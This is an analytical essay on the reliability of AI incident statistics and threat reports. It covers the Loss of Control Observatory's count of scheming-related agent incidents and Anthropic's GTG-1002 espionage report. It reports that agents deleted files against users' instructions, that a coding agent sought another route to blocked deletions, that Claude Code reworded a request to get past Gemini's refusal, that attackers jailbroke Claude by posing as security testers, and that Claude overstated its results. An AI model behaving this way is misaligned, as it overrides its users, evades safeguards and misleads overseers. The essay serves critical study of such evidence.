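Outside review before publication would have had the best chance of stopping the ransomware paper. Anyone who added up a column in one of its tables could have found the problem with the total, and a researcher who tracked the groups could have challenged the labels. The paper was dated April, and Sivesind was still repeating its figure in September. Outside review does delay publication, and Hugging Face was right to publish quickly because its users needed to replace their access tokens. But a company can issue an urgent warning immediately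 and hold back its statistics and broader claims for a month so that somebody outside can read them first.

Publishing negative findings would help reduce bias in which cases organisations choose to report, a problem that disclosure and ordinary review mostly do not address. The curl result was valuable because it was disappointing, and it came from a user of Mythos Preview who had no reason to hide it. When a vendor reports no misuse of its own newest models, the report is weak evidence unless the vendor explains how it searched. Even Anthropic's 141,006 test runs are hard to interpret without knowing how many had a working internet connection, because Claude could not have reached an outside system from the others.

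The negative findings readers most need are those that make a threat look smaller or a product look worse, such as suspected AI attacks that turned out not to involve AI, and attacks in which the model's help made no difference. A vendor has little commercial reason to volunteer these, so it would have to commit to publishing them before it knew the results. It could release the same table every quarter, listing how many cases its analysts opened, how many they confirmed had involved AI, and how many they dropped and why.

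## Counting incidents and claiming trends

A rise in recorded AI incidents does not by itself show that more incidents happened. A database includes only the incidents that somebody noticed, reported and entered, so any conclusion about the rest is an inference. This matters when a company publishes the same table of cases every quarter, because readers will look for a trend.

### What goes into a count

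A simple formula shows what a count depends on:

**recorded incidents = events × share noticed × share reported × share accepted**

The last share covers everything a database's editors or software do with reports, including searching for, screening and merging them. In this invented example, AI agents delete files against their users' wishes 10,000 times in each of two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
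|---|---|---|
| Events | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share noticed | 20% | 30% |
| Share of those reported | 10% | 16% |
| Share of those accepted | 40% | 50% |
| **Recorded incidents** | **80** | **240** |

An AI incident database's count could triple in its second year even if the agents behave no worse. Users might have better activity logs that year, a widely shared story might encourage more of them to post, and the database might hire another editor. Together, these modest changes could produce the increase.

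A database that records 1 per cent of incidents every year misses nearly all of them, but its total still rises and falls with the real one. If that percentage changes by an unknown amount, the total is no longer a reliable guide to the trend.

All three shares can change suddenly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude broke into three organisations during testing earlier in 2026 and that the break-ins went undetected at the time, so a count published in June would have missed all three. Companies also know of far more events than they report. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios story from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models behaved unexpectedly. Many of these would not qualify as incidents, but the AI Incident Database had only reached number 1618 by the end of July. If either company published a tenth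 of its cases, public counts could rise sharply even if no new events occurred.

The number of incidents equals the number of times people use AI multiplied by the share of those uses that go wrong. If five times as many people run agents that behave as before, incidents should increase about fivefold. That increase matters to someone planning for total harm, but it isn't evidence that the models have become more dangerous.

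### The AI Incident Database's warnings

The AI Incident Database added 148 incident records between May and July 2026, at least 15 of them about Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of AI-generated media around the country's election prompted a search of local coverage, which turned up earlier cases that the foreign press had mostly ignored. A chart of new records by country would show a surge in Kosovo that came partly from one editor's research. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

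Dates cause similar problems. The batch includes events from as early as 2020, while several agent incidents from late July missed the cut-off and will appear in the next one. Counts by event date usually understate recent incidents because editors have not caught up, while counts by entry date reflect the editors' workload as much as anything else.

The records also vary widely in scale, but each adds one to the total. One covers an automated moderation system at Discord that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Another covers a couple who received a fake picture of their lost puppy with a demand for a vet's fee. The OECD's monitor logged a news story about more than 300 incidents as one incident.

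In their guide, Atherton and McGregor give researchers several warnings about using the database for statistics:

- **It has no denominator.** The database does not record how often people use each system, so its counts are not safety rates. A company may have many entries because it sells many products.
- **Its coverage is uneven.** Wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports are likely to be overrepresented. Harm inside private organisations or in routine administration is easier to miss. A country with no entries may still have had incidents.
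- **Its totals can change without any new incidents.** If editors merge two records for the same company, that company's total can jump overnight. Researchers should therefore note the date on which they downloaded the data.

Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to counter the English-language bias by searching local outlets and using other languages. This makes the database more representative, but it also raises the count, which can be mistaken for a rise in incidents.

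Dividing incident counts by the wrong denominator can still produce a misleading trend. The OECD notes on its AI incident monitor that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share could fall because AI has become safer, or because newspapers are writing more about AI companies' finances.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

News-based databases miss most of the small failures that users encounter at work. With funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, set up the Loss of Control Observatory to find these failures in posts on X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its first results.

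They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers intend. But they count a broader class of "scheming-related" incidents, which need only one of the two elements. An agent that openly disobeys an instruction can therefore qualify. The count had four stages:

1. **Collection.** Software gathered 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, included a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm (such as "sabotage" or "yikes"), and had an image or a link to a shared chat.
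2. **Screening.** A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. This left 183,420.
3. **Scoring.** Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including any screenshots, and gave it a score from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. **Merging.** The researchers combined posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. One event alone, in which an agent kept deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop, accounted for 112 posts.

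In one typical incident, a coding agent that could not delete certain files looked for another way to do it. In another, Gemini refused to transcribe a video for Claude Code, which then rewrote its request to present the job as help for people with hearing impairments. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the more severe cases, such as deleted databases, might be better explained by an agent misunderstanding its instructions.

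The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. To check whether people were simply talking more about the subject, the researchers compared this increase with the growth in posts that passed the screening (1.7-fold) and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI (1.3-fold).

This comparison is the best part of the study because it shows that a general increase in complaints can't explain the whole rise. If screened posts are a fair measure of reporting, a 2.9-fold increase remains (4.9 ÷ 1.7). But this remainder is an increase in the share of posts that scored 5 or more, which could be due to users learning to post clearer evidence or to wider use of agents. OpenClaw, the free software behind many of the incidents, came out in November 2025, early in the study.

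The researchers' statistical tests show that random variation is very unlikely to explain the growth. Their basic model estimates growth of about 47 per cent a month. After they control for the volume of posts about scheming and negative posts about AI, their reported coefficient implies roughly 27 per cent. Even a very small p-value cannot show whether the events or the reporting of them changed.

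### How reliable the scores are

To test the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose 52 posts, some of which contained examples of the behaviours they were looking for. Two experts scored each post, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70. The researchers then compared nine AI models with the experts' consensus. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.77.

The model did not necessarily outperform the experts. A consensus of two people is usually less erratic than either person alone, so it is easier to agree with. The researchers also chose the best-performing model using the same 52 posts, which tends to inflate its score.

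A more serious problem is that suitable posts are rare. Only 895 of the screened posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly passed one in 500 of the unsuitable posts, about 365 of the 895 (41 per cent) would be false reports. A test on 52 hand-picked posts could easily miss an error rate that low. Having people check a random sample of the 895, along with some posts that scored 4, would be much more informative.

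Merging introduced some errors too. Software had grouped five posts about Replit, an AI coding product, and the reviewers split them into five incidents. According to the researchers' descriptions, two of the posts were about the same deleted database, two were about the same wiped codebase, and one was a round-up of several products' failures. The database deletion also appears to be one that made the news in July 2025, three months before the study period. Mistakes like these probably have little effect on a fivefold rise, but they show that a post can appear months after the event it describes.

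### Testing the study against the standards

ICD 203 keeps likelihood and confidence separate, but the Observatory's score combines strength of evidence with seriousness. A post scores 5 if it has clear evidence and scheming-related behaviour is more plausible than an ordinary error, but it has at least one weakness: the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor, or there are doubts about credibility. The same score could therefore describe a minor incident with good evidence or a serious one with poor evidence. The model also scored each post for harm, but the researchers used only the combined score to decide which posts to count.

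| Score | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 74% |
| 6 | 152 | 22% |
| 7 | 29 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% |

Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion. If the researchers had required a 6, the total would have been 182. The monthly trend for those 182 would be a useful check, because a rise that appeared only among the 5s would look more like a change in borderline cases. The top score went to the matplotlib episode, even though nobody has confirmed that the agent acted without human direction.

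The study does better on alternative explanations. Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify four ways a post could mislead them: a fake transcript, an exaggerated claim, an ordinary error that looks like scheming, and an experiment presented as real use. They told the model to mark down all four and, when unsure, to choose the lower score and assume an ordinary error. They also looked into the background of some incidents themselves. But most of these safeguards depend on one model's judgment of one post. A careful forgery would pass, since the model cannot check a screenshot against the developer's logs.

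They compare their approach with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but together they can alert a regulator to a problem. The comparison is a good argument for having an observatory but a weaker one for using it to measure trends, because reports about a medicine can also increase when more people take it or when a newspaper runs a story about it. A regulator can at least compare the reports with the number of prescriptions, but the Observatory has no equivalent figure for AI agents.

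Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine how prone models are to scheme, which would require data on all the interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. They also call for more work on what is driving the increase. Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says* nevertheless repeats the Guardian's description of a "five-fold rise in misbehavior", although the fivefold rise was in the number of incidents found in posts.

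### The Observatory's mid-2026 figures

The Observatory's next widely reported figure was 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) called this a "record pace".

How high July's count looks depends on the period it is compared with. Its 306 incidents were nearly double June's, but they average 9.9 a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in February and March. The claim of a record may refer to the 30 days to 7 August, which averaged 11.3 a day according to DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), an automatically generated news item. Anyone who takes the rise since June as evidence that AI systems are behaving worse should also explain why June was so much lower than early March.

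News in July could also have affected the count. Users who read about the Hugging Face break-in and the other agent incidents disclosed that month may have watched their own agents more closely or been quicker to post what they saw.

The cumulative total is even harder to interpret because its start date is unclear, so readers cannot convert it into a rate. Sina's headline gives 1,664 incidents for 2026. DoNews gives the same number as a running total to 9 August and dates the Observatory's founding to February. The News International dates the start of monitoring to November, but the first study covered posts from October.

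According to Eastern Eye, software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, and the Observatory thinks its figures probably underestimate the problem. The Observatory is very likely right, since most people who see an agent misbehave will not post about it on X. But we cannot tell from an undercount whether the real number is rising or falling.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Companies that run AI models can avoid some of these problems, because they don't have to wait for users to post. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of that period to 56.1 per cent in the second.

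Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. They add the parts instead of multiplying them so that a zero on one does not make the whole score zero. An inexperienced user who means no harm but accidentally produces a working cyber weapon can therefore score highly, as can a criminal whose malware never reached a victim. This makes sense for deciding which accounts deserve attention, but Guru and colleagues caution that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

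Several explanations other than more dangerous attackers could account for the rise:

- **Detection changed.** Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If new tools were especially good at finding serious misuse, the share of serious cases would rise.
- **Selection changed.** They chose accounts for which they had enough detail to identify specific hacking techniques. If investigators wrote fuller summaries of the worst cases in the second half, more of those cases would have qualified.
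- **Claude changed.** A more capable model can contribute more to the same request, which could raise a user's score even if the user's aims and skill stayed the same.
- **Low-risk users left.** Some may have moved to other companies' models or to open-weight ones.

Guru and colleagues support their interpretation with changes in what the accounts were doing. Looking up accounts on a target system became 8.9 per cent more common and automated data theft 6.2 per cent more common, while developing malware and other tools fell by 12 per cent. These changes fit a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but they are small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves. The mismatch could have arisen because many accounts were close to the boundary between low and medium risk, so a slight rise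 in scores moved many of them across it. The average score for each half would show whether this happened.

They also tested whether the score depended too heavily on the user's technical skill. Leaving skill out hardly changed the ranking of the accounts, which supports the ranking but doesn't test the trend.

Guru and colleagues go further and write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the percentages are not enough to establish that. If 582 of the accounts came from the first half and 250 from the second, the number rated medium risk or higher would have fallen from 195 to 140 even as the share rose as reported. Counting accounts also doesn't give the number of attackers, since one person can open several.

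Anthropic could make the trend much more convincing by drawing a random sample of banned accounts from each half-year and having analysts score them without knowing the dates. This would address bias in the choice of accounts and any drift in the scoring. To account for any changes in detection, Anthropic would also need to run the same detection tools on a random sample of all accounts, banned or not, from both periods.

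### Wording that the evidence can support

How strongly a writer claims a trend should depend on which parts of the formula they have measured or held constant. The figures below for agent tasks are invented.

| Evidence | Wording it can support |
|---|---|
| A count of new records | "The database added 148 records between May and July." |
| Two counts made with the same method | "Recorded incidents rose from 158 in June to 306 in July." |
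| A count that rises faster than a measure of reporting | "Well-documented reports rose faster than discussion of the subject. More incidents or better evidence could explain the difference." |
| A count and a measure of use | "Recorded incidents rose from 2 to 3 per million agent tasks." |
| Random samples of logs, checked in the same way in both periods | "Incidents very likely became more common, rising from about 20 to 30 per million agent tasks." |
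| The same test given to successive models | "The newer model does this more often in the test." |

Only AI developers and large deployers are likely to have the records needed for the rows on agent tasks. A controlled test can show that a model's behaviour has changed, but the change may not appear in ordinary use.

The Observatory's first study fits the third row. With ICD 203's terms added, its main finding could read:

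The Observatory identified 65 incidents from posts on X in the 32 days to 12 November 2025 and 319 in the 32 days to 12 March 2026. The real number of such incidents likely (55–80%) also rose. Confidence in this judgment is low because the count depends on what users chose to post, and three-quarters of the incidents only just met the threshold. The data do not show whether agents became more likely to misbehave on any given task. Developers' records of how many tasks their agents carried out would help settle that.

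Anthropic's finding needs wording that limits it to the accounts studied:

Anthropic selected 832 banned accounts because it had detailed evidence about them. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 to 56.1 per cent between two six-month periods. Anthropic has not shown how much of this rise is due to changes in attackers' behaviour, rather than changes in detection, in the selection of accounts or in Claude's abilities.

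## Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report, claim by claim

Anthropic published its most widely discussed threat report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on 13 November. It describes how an actor labelled GTG-1002 used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group, and the case was the first of its kind.

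The evidence for these claims varies a lot.

| Claim | What Anthropic could observe | What it inferred | Basis given in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign happened | Prompts, outputs and tool use on its own accounts | That some intrusions succeeded | It "validated" them, without explaining how |
| AI did most of the work | The number, speed and pattern of requests | Claude's share of the work | The kinds of analysis used, but no count |
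| The group was state-sponsored | Network traffic, working hours and targets | Who the operators were and who backed them | None |
| It was the first such case | Misuse of Claude, and what others had published | That nobody had documented an earlier one | None |

### Whether the campaign happened

This is the strongest of the four claims because it concerns activity on Anthropic's own platform. In the report, Anthropic also makes the embarrassing admission that the operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as security testers.

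The claim that some intrusions succeeded is less certain. Anthropic warns that Claude "frequently overstated findings" during the campaign and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. A log in which Claude reports a break-in is therefore poor evidence that it happened. Anthropic notified affected organisations, so it may have checked with them, but it doesn't say so in the report. Anthropic could have met ICD 203's first standard, on describing sources, by stating how many victims found traces of the intruder on their own systems.

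The figure of 30 refers to targets, but other people soon used it to mean something else. SC Media kept the original meaning when it put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 per cent, taking "a handful" to mean three to five. But CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that the hackers had used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations". Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, wrote of about 30 "US targets". Logan Graham, Anthropic's witness at a congressional hearing in December, described them as systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies", which changed the unit from organisations to systems, and one organisation can have many systems.

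### How much of the work AI did

Anthropic writes that the operation's pace "proves" the AI worked autonomously, and that its analysis of request volumes and activity patterns "confirms" the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Both claims are judgments worded as facts, so they fail the third standard, which requires separating information from inference.

The pace of requests is also weaker evidence than it first appeared. Anthropic's blog post about the report originally described "thousands of requests per second". The next day, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower, and added a dated notice. A person could not type several requests a second, but a simple script could send them. The speed is therefore good evidence of automation, but it does not show how much of the work the AI did.

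The percentage also lacks a consistent unit. In the report, Claude does 80 to 90 per cent of "tactical work", while humans contribute 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". In the blog post, AI performs 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign". The report's two worked examples list what Claude and the humans did and how long each took, and Claude's share in them varies with what one counts.

| Example | Actions by Claude and by humans | Claude's share of actions | Time spent by Claude and by humans | Claude's share of time |
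|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a flaw | 14 and 2 | 88% | 1–4 hours and 2–10 minutes | 86–99% |
| Extracting a database | 9 and 2 | 82% | 2–6 hours and 5–20 minutes | 86–99% |

Counting actions happens to produce figures in Anthropic's range, but the result depends on how finely someone divides the work. For example, "Reviews AI findings" counts as one action, even though the report says the operators had to validate all of Claude's claimed results carefully because of its errors.

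Neither measure includes the work of building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the whole system and "what was human intensive". Counting that work would lower the AI's share, perhaps by a lot.

Graham gave a clearer definition at the December hearing, recorded in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). His written statement says that Claude automated 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's tasks, and that humans reviewed its output and directed it in the rest. He also gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. He was right to call the estimate preliminary, but he supported neither figure with a list of tasks or a comparison with a human team.

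By then, two US senators had restated the claim more strongly. Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director that Claude had executed 80 to 90 per cent of the operation "without any human involvement". The blog post estimates that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign.

### Who was behind it

The full report attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving a reason. A New York Times story, republished by The Star as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons soon after the report's publication, and Graham gave Congress a similar list five weeks after it.

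| Published clue | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups | Shared or rented infrastructure, or copied methods |
| The targets suited China's Ministry of State Security | Thieves hoping to sell secrets, or another government with similar interests |
| The operators kept office hours, took lunch breaks and had weekends off | Any organised team in the same time zone |
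| They stopped work for a Chinese holiday | Any organised team in China |

The last two clues help locate the operators but provide little evidence of who paid them. The first could be strong evidence of state sponsorship, depending on how distinctive the overlap was, but Anthropic has described it the least. Klein said he could not disclose everything that pointed to China.

The holiday evidence also needs more detail. CyberScoop's account of Klein's evidence mentions one holiday, while Graham's statement refers to "Chinese national holidays", and neither gives a date. Anthropic's published timeline points to September, but China's National Day holiday doesn't begin until 1 October. The operators may have taken a different day off, or Anthropic may have looked at a longer period, but readers can't check either explanation.

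The report also does not meet the fourth standard, because it considers no other culprit. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use a closely monitored American model when they could build something in-house. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham testified that they used American technology because it was the best available. Both explanations assume that the state was involved.

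A more serious rival explanation is that the GTG-1002 operators were ambitious freelancers in China, who could plausibly match several of the clues in the case. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probed foreign government networks and ran teams of AI agents. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic doesn't state that the operators worked for the Chinese government.

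Anthropic also writes in the 2026 report that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In 2025 it had stressed that GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally coordinated. If those traits contributed to the attribution, Anthropic now has a reason to revisit that attribution.

### How the attribution changed

Anthropic has worded the attribution in several ways.

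| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic's full report | "conducted by a Chinese state-sponsored group" |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic's blog post | "we assess with high confidence" that it was such a group |
| 17 December 2025 | Graham's spoken testimony | "a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party" |
| 17 December 2025 | Graham's written testimony | "We assess with high confidence" that it was such a group |
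| September 2026 | Anthropic's next threat report | "a suspected state-sponsored campaign" |

The full report and the blog post came out on the same day, but only the post marks the attribution as an assessment. Someone who read only the full report could have taken the attribution for an established fact. The post's correction notice doesn't mention the difference.

"Suspected" could be a new house style, since the 2026 report applies it to state-sponsored groups in general. But it sounds much weaker than "high confidence", and a reader who compares the two can't tell whether Anthropic has become less sure. The seventh standard calls for an explanation when a judgment differs from an earlier one. If only the wording changed, one sentence would have been enough: "We now write 'suspected' for all such groups, and our assessment of GTG-1002 has not changed."

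Others who repeated the claim also kept its uncertainty in some places and dropped it in others. On 26 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) sent Anthropic's chief executive a letter describing the operation as "conducted by a PRC state-sponsored group". The committee's press release that day, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), kept the phrase "assessed with high confidence". At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said that "the Chinese government" had just launched an AI-powered attack "against our country". He named the government itself rather than a group it sponsored, and described an operation against foreign and global targets as an attack on the United States.

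### Whether it was the first

Anthropic makes two claims to a first but hedges only one. It calls the campaign "what we believe is the first documented case" of a large cyberattack run mostly without human direction. It then writes, without "we believe", that the campaign "marks the first documented case" of agentic AI gaining access to confirmed high-value targets. Both claims depend on a search of what others had published, and the report doesn't describe one.

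The claims to be "first" also depend on their qualifications. State-backed hackers had used AI before. The New York Times story notes earlier reports by Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic's report in August 2025 that Chinese hackers had used its AI against targets in Vietnam. So "first" can only refer to the degree of autonomy, the scale or the importance of the victims, and Anthropic sets no threshold for any of them.

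At the hearing, Graham dropped most of these qualifications. He said that, to Anthropic's understanding, this was the first time that "sophisticated state actors" would seek out and use such models. That claim is hard to defend given the earlier reports. Klein's statement to CyberScoop that this was "the most autonomous misuse we've seen" is much easier to defend, because it covers only what Anthropic can know.

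The report has a similar problem with its claim about other models. It usefully describes its source by acknowledging that Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. In the same sentence, it judges that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". That judgment may be correct, but the report offers no evidence from any other model.

### The missing indicators

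Many security specialists objected that the report gave them nothing to search for. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the MIT ransomware paper, wrote that it had "no indicators of compromise" and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack quotes a researcher known as djnn, who complained that little of the information was verifiable and that the report did not explain who was at risk. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often humans intervened and how reliable Claude's output was.

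Some critics also had interests at stake. Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released such models.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

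There are good reasons to keep some indicators private, since publishing them can show attackers which of their traces investigators found, and some details might identify a victim. Organisations that receive them privately can still block the same attacker. But an organisation without a sharing agreement can't use old addresses or domain names to check whether the group visited its network in September, and readers can't use the indicators to test the public claims.

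The case for withholding the basis of the attribution is much weaker. Anthropic could have withheld every address and still written that it relied on infrastructure overlaps, targets and working hours, which is the kind of description ICD 206's source summary statement is for. Klein and Graham gave these grounds in public soon afterwards, and apparently did not think that doing so would help the attackers.

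Indicators would have answered only some of the critics' questions. A list of domain names can help establish that an intrusion happened, and sometimes who was responsible, but not what share of the work Claude did. To show that share, Anthropic would have had to publish its method of counting or let an outside reviewer apply one to a sample of the logs.

### What governments have said

China's response is weak evidence. On 14 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report but criticised "accusations made without evidence". Beijing regularly rejects such accusations, so it would probably have responded much the same way whether this one was true or false.

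SC Media noted soon after publication that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution. Hassan and Ernst asked the National Cyber Director to say by 9 January 2026 which US agencies had taken part in the investigation and whether the group had targeted American agencies or contractors. ExecutiveGov reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, noted the use of AI in data extortion during 2025, but that is a different activity from espionage.

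The House committee's letter has only one source for the attribution, Anthropic, though Congress has repeated the company's account so many times that it can look confirmed. The letter refers to Anthropic's disclosures "combined with public reporting", but 11 of its 12 footnotes cite Anthropic's report. The other cites a Wall Street Journal story about the campaign, published the same day as the report.

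### What improved by September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report is considerably better sourced. It publishes indicators for several cases, such as internet addresses and domain names, so Anthropic evidently no longer thinks that all such material must stay private. It also uses outside evidence more often. It links the Russian group GTG-20006 to public reporting on Midnight Blizzard and cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same method of stealing data through hotel networks. In a case of Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, investigators from the project All Eyes on Wagner supplied the original tip and independently confirmed who was involved.

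The report is also more open about what Anthropic doesn't know. It traces a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, but says that Anthropic could not confirm which customers paid for the content and found no evidence that any government directed it. It gives audience figures from one operator's own software but warns that Anthropic could not verify them. It also warns that its cases are not typical, a warning missing from the 2025 report, which covered one exceptional case.

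The weaknesses that remain are mostly in the analysis. Anthropic assesses "with high confidence" that four accounts supplied content to Russian state media, but doesn't define the term there. Readers need a definition most when they can't see the evidence, so the omission does little harm in this case. Anthropic describes its evidence, including a post on a Sputnik account that exactly matched text Claude had written.

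Anthropic still gives rival explanations too little attention. It calls the GTG-10007 case a "sustained espionage operation", yet reports that the operators directed their hands-on efforts only at victims in China. Foreign espionage is not the obvious explanation for that. The operators might have been practising, stealing for profit or working for a domestic client, and Anthropic doesn't weigh these possibilities in the case study.

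Anthropic still makes claims about the AI's share of the work without giving a count. In one theft of login tokens from more than 40 organisations, it writes that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work". Elsewhere, the report more usefully distinguishes between actors who asked Claude for advice, those who had it attack targets they chose one by one, and those who left agents running for hours or days. A reader can understand these levels without knowing how a percentage was calculated.

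### How other companies handled similar evidence

The security company Volexity shows how to explain confidence without a long methodology. In October 2025, a month before Anthropic's report, it assessed with "a high degree of confidence" that UTA0388, a hacking group believed to have links to China, used language models. The Stack quotes Volexity as saying that such a judgment is difficult because "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence". Volexity then listed its reasons, which were the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns. It also published indicators. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from what the attackers did to their victims. Anthropic knew that the attackers in its case used AI but had to infer who they were, and its report did not give the reasons for that judgment.

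AI developers have found other ways to make their findings easier to use. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report matched attackers' behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, according to The Stack. It also described some of their malware as being of "low-to-mid maturity". At the December hearing, Royal Hansen of Google said the company had found malware that used AI models to rewrite itself while running, but called the development "still nascent". Such descriptions help defenders judge how advanced a threat is, but don't show how sure the company is about who was behind it.

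### The attribution, rewritten

Anthropic has seen evidence that it hasn't published, so it may be entitled to more confidence than an outsider. Using only the published facts, and keeping likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, the key judgment could read:

> A Chinese state-sponsored group likely (55–80%) ran the campaign. The strongest evidence is an overlap with infrastructure and behaviour seen in earlier state-sponsored operations. Confidence in the judgment is low because this evidence comes from Anthropic alone, which has not described it in detail. The choice of targets also suggests an intelligence agency. The operators' office hours and their break for a Chinese holiday suggest that the team was in China, but do not indicate who employed it. The main alternative is a group in China that stole information on its own initiative, perhaps to sell. Evidence that criminals used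 the same infrastructure would make state sponsorship less likely, and confirmation from a government or company with its own evidence would make it more likely.

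## Building the standards into reporting rules and checking them

Nothing requires an AI company that describes its sources well in one report to do so in the next. Reporting formats and laws could make good practice routine. Current formats and laws require a description of the incident and often a statement of its cause, but none has a place for the writer to state how sure they are.

### What reporting formats require

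The most detailed format is *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2*, which ETSI, a European standards body, published in March 2026. It has 30 fields, only eight of them compulsory. One field is for the version of the format, and the other 29 match the criteria in a reporting framework that the OECD published in February 2025.

The format handles evidence fairly well. Submitters must link to supporting material and give their affiliation, so a reader can tell whether a report comes from the system's developer, a user or someone the incident affected. They can also include the steps needed to reproduce the incident.

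Causation is more of a problem, because there is no field for likelihood or confidence. Submitters must state how the AI system relates to the incident, with choices such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error". Someone who suspects that an AI system caused an accident and someone who has proved it would both choose "direct cause". The written specification lets people add their own text, so a submitter could write "suspected direct cause". But the machine-readable version, which software would use to check submissions, allows only the six fixed answers.

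That version also needs proofreading. It lacks several commas, so software can't read it as printed. Its severity scale lists "incident" twice and leaves out "disaster", the most serious level in the OECD's framework.

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents, but only one clearly has practical effect today. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. They must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay, according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has issued a template for these reports.

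The other duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. It was due to start in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. The main rules for many high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

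Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act's remaining provisions took effect. Read literally, the duty to report is therefore already in force. But it probably has little practical effect yet, because the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The reporting form must cover the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could fill in all four items without describing any evidence.

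| Rule or format | Evidence | Cause | Confidence | Later versions |
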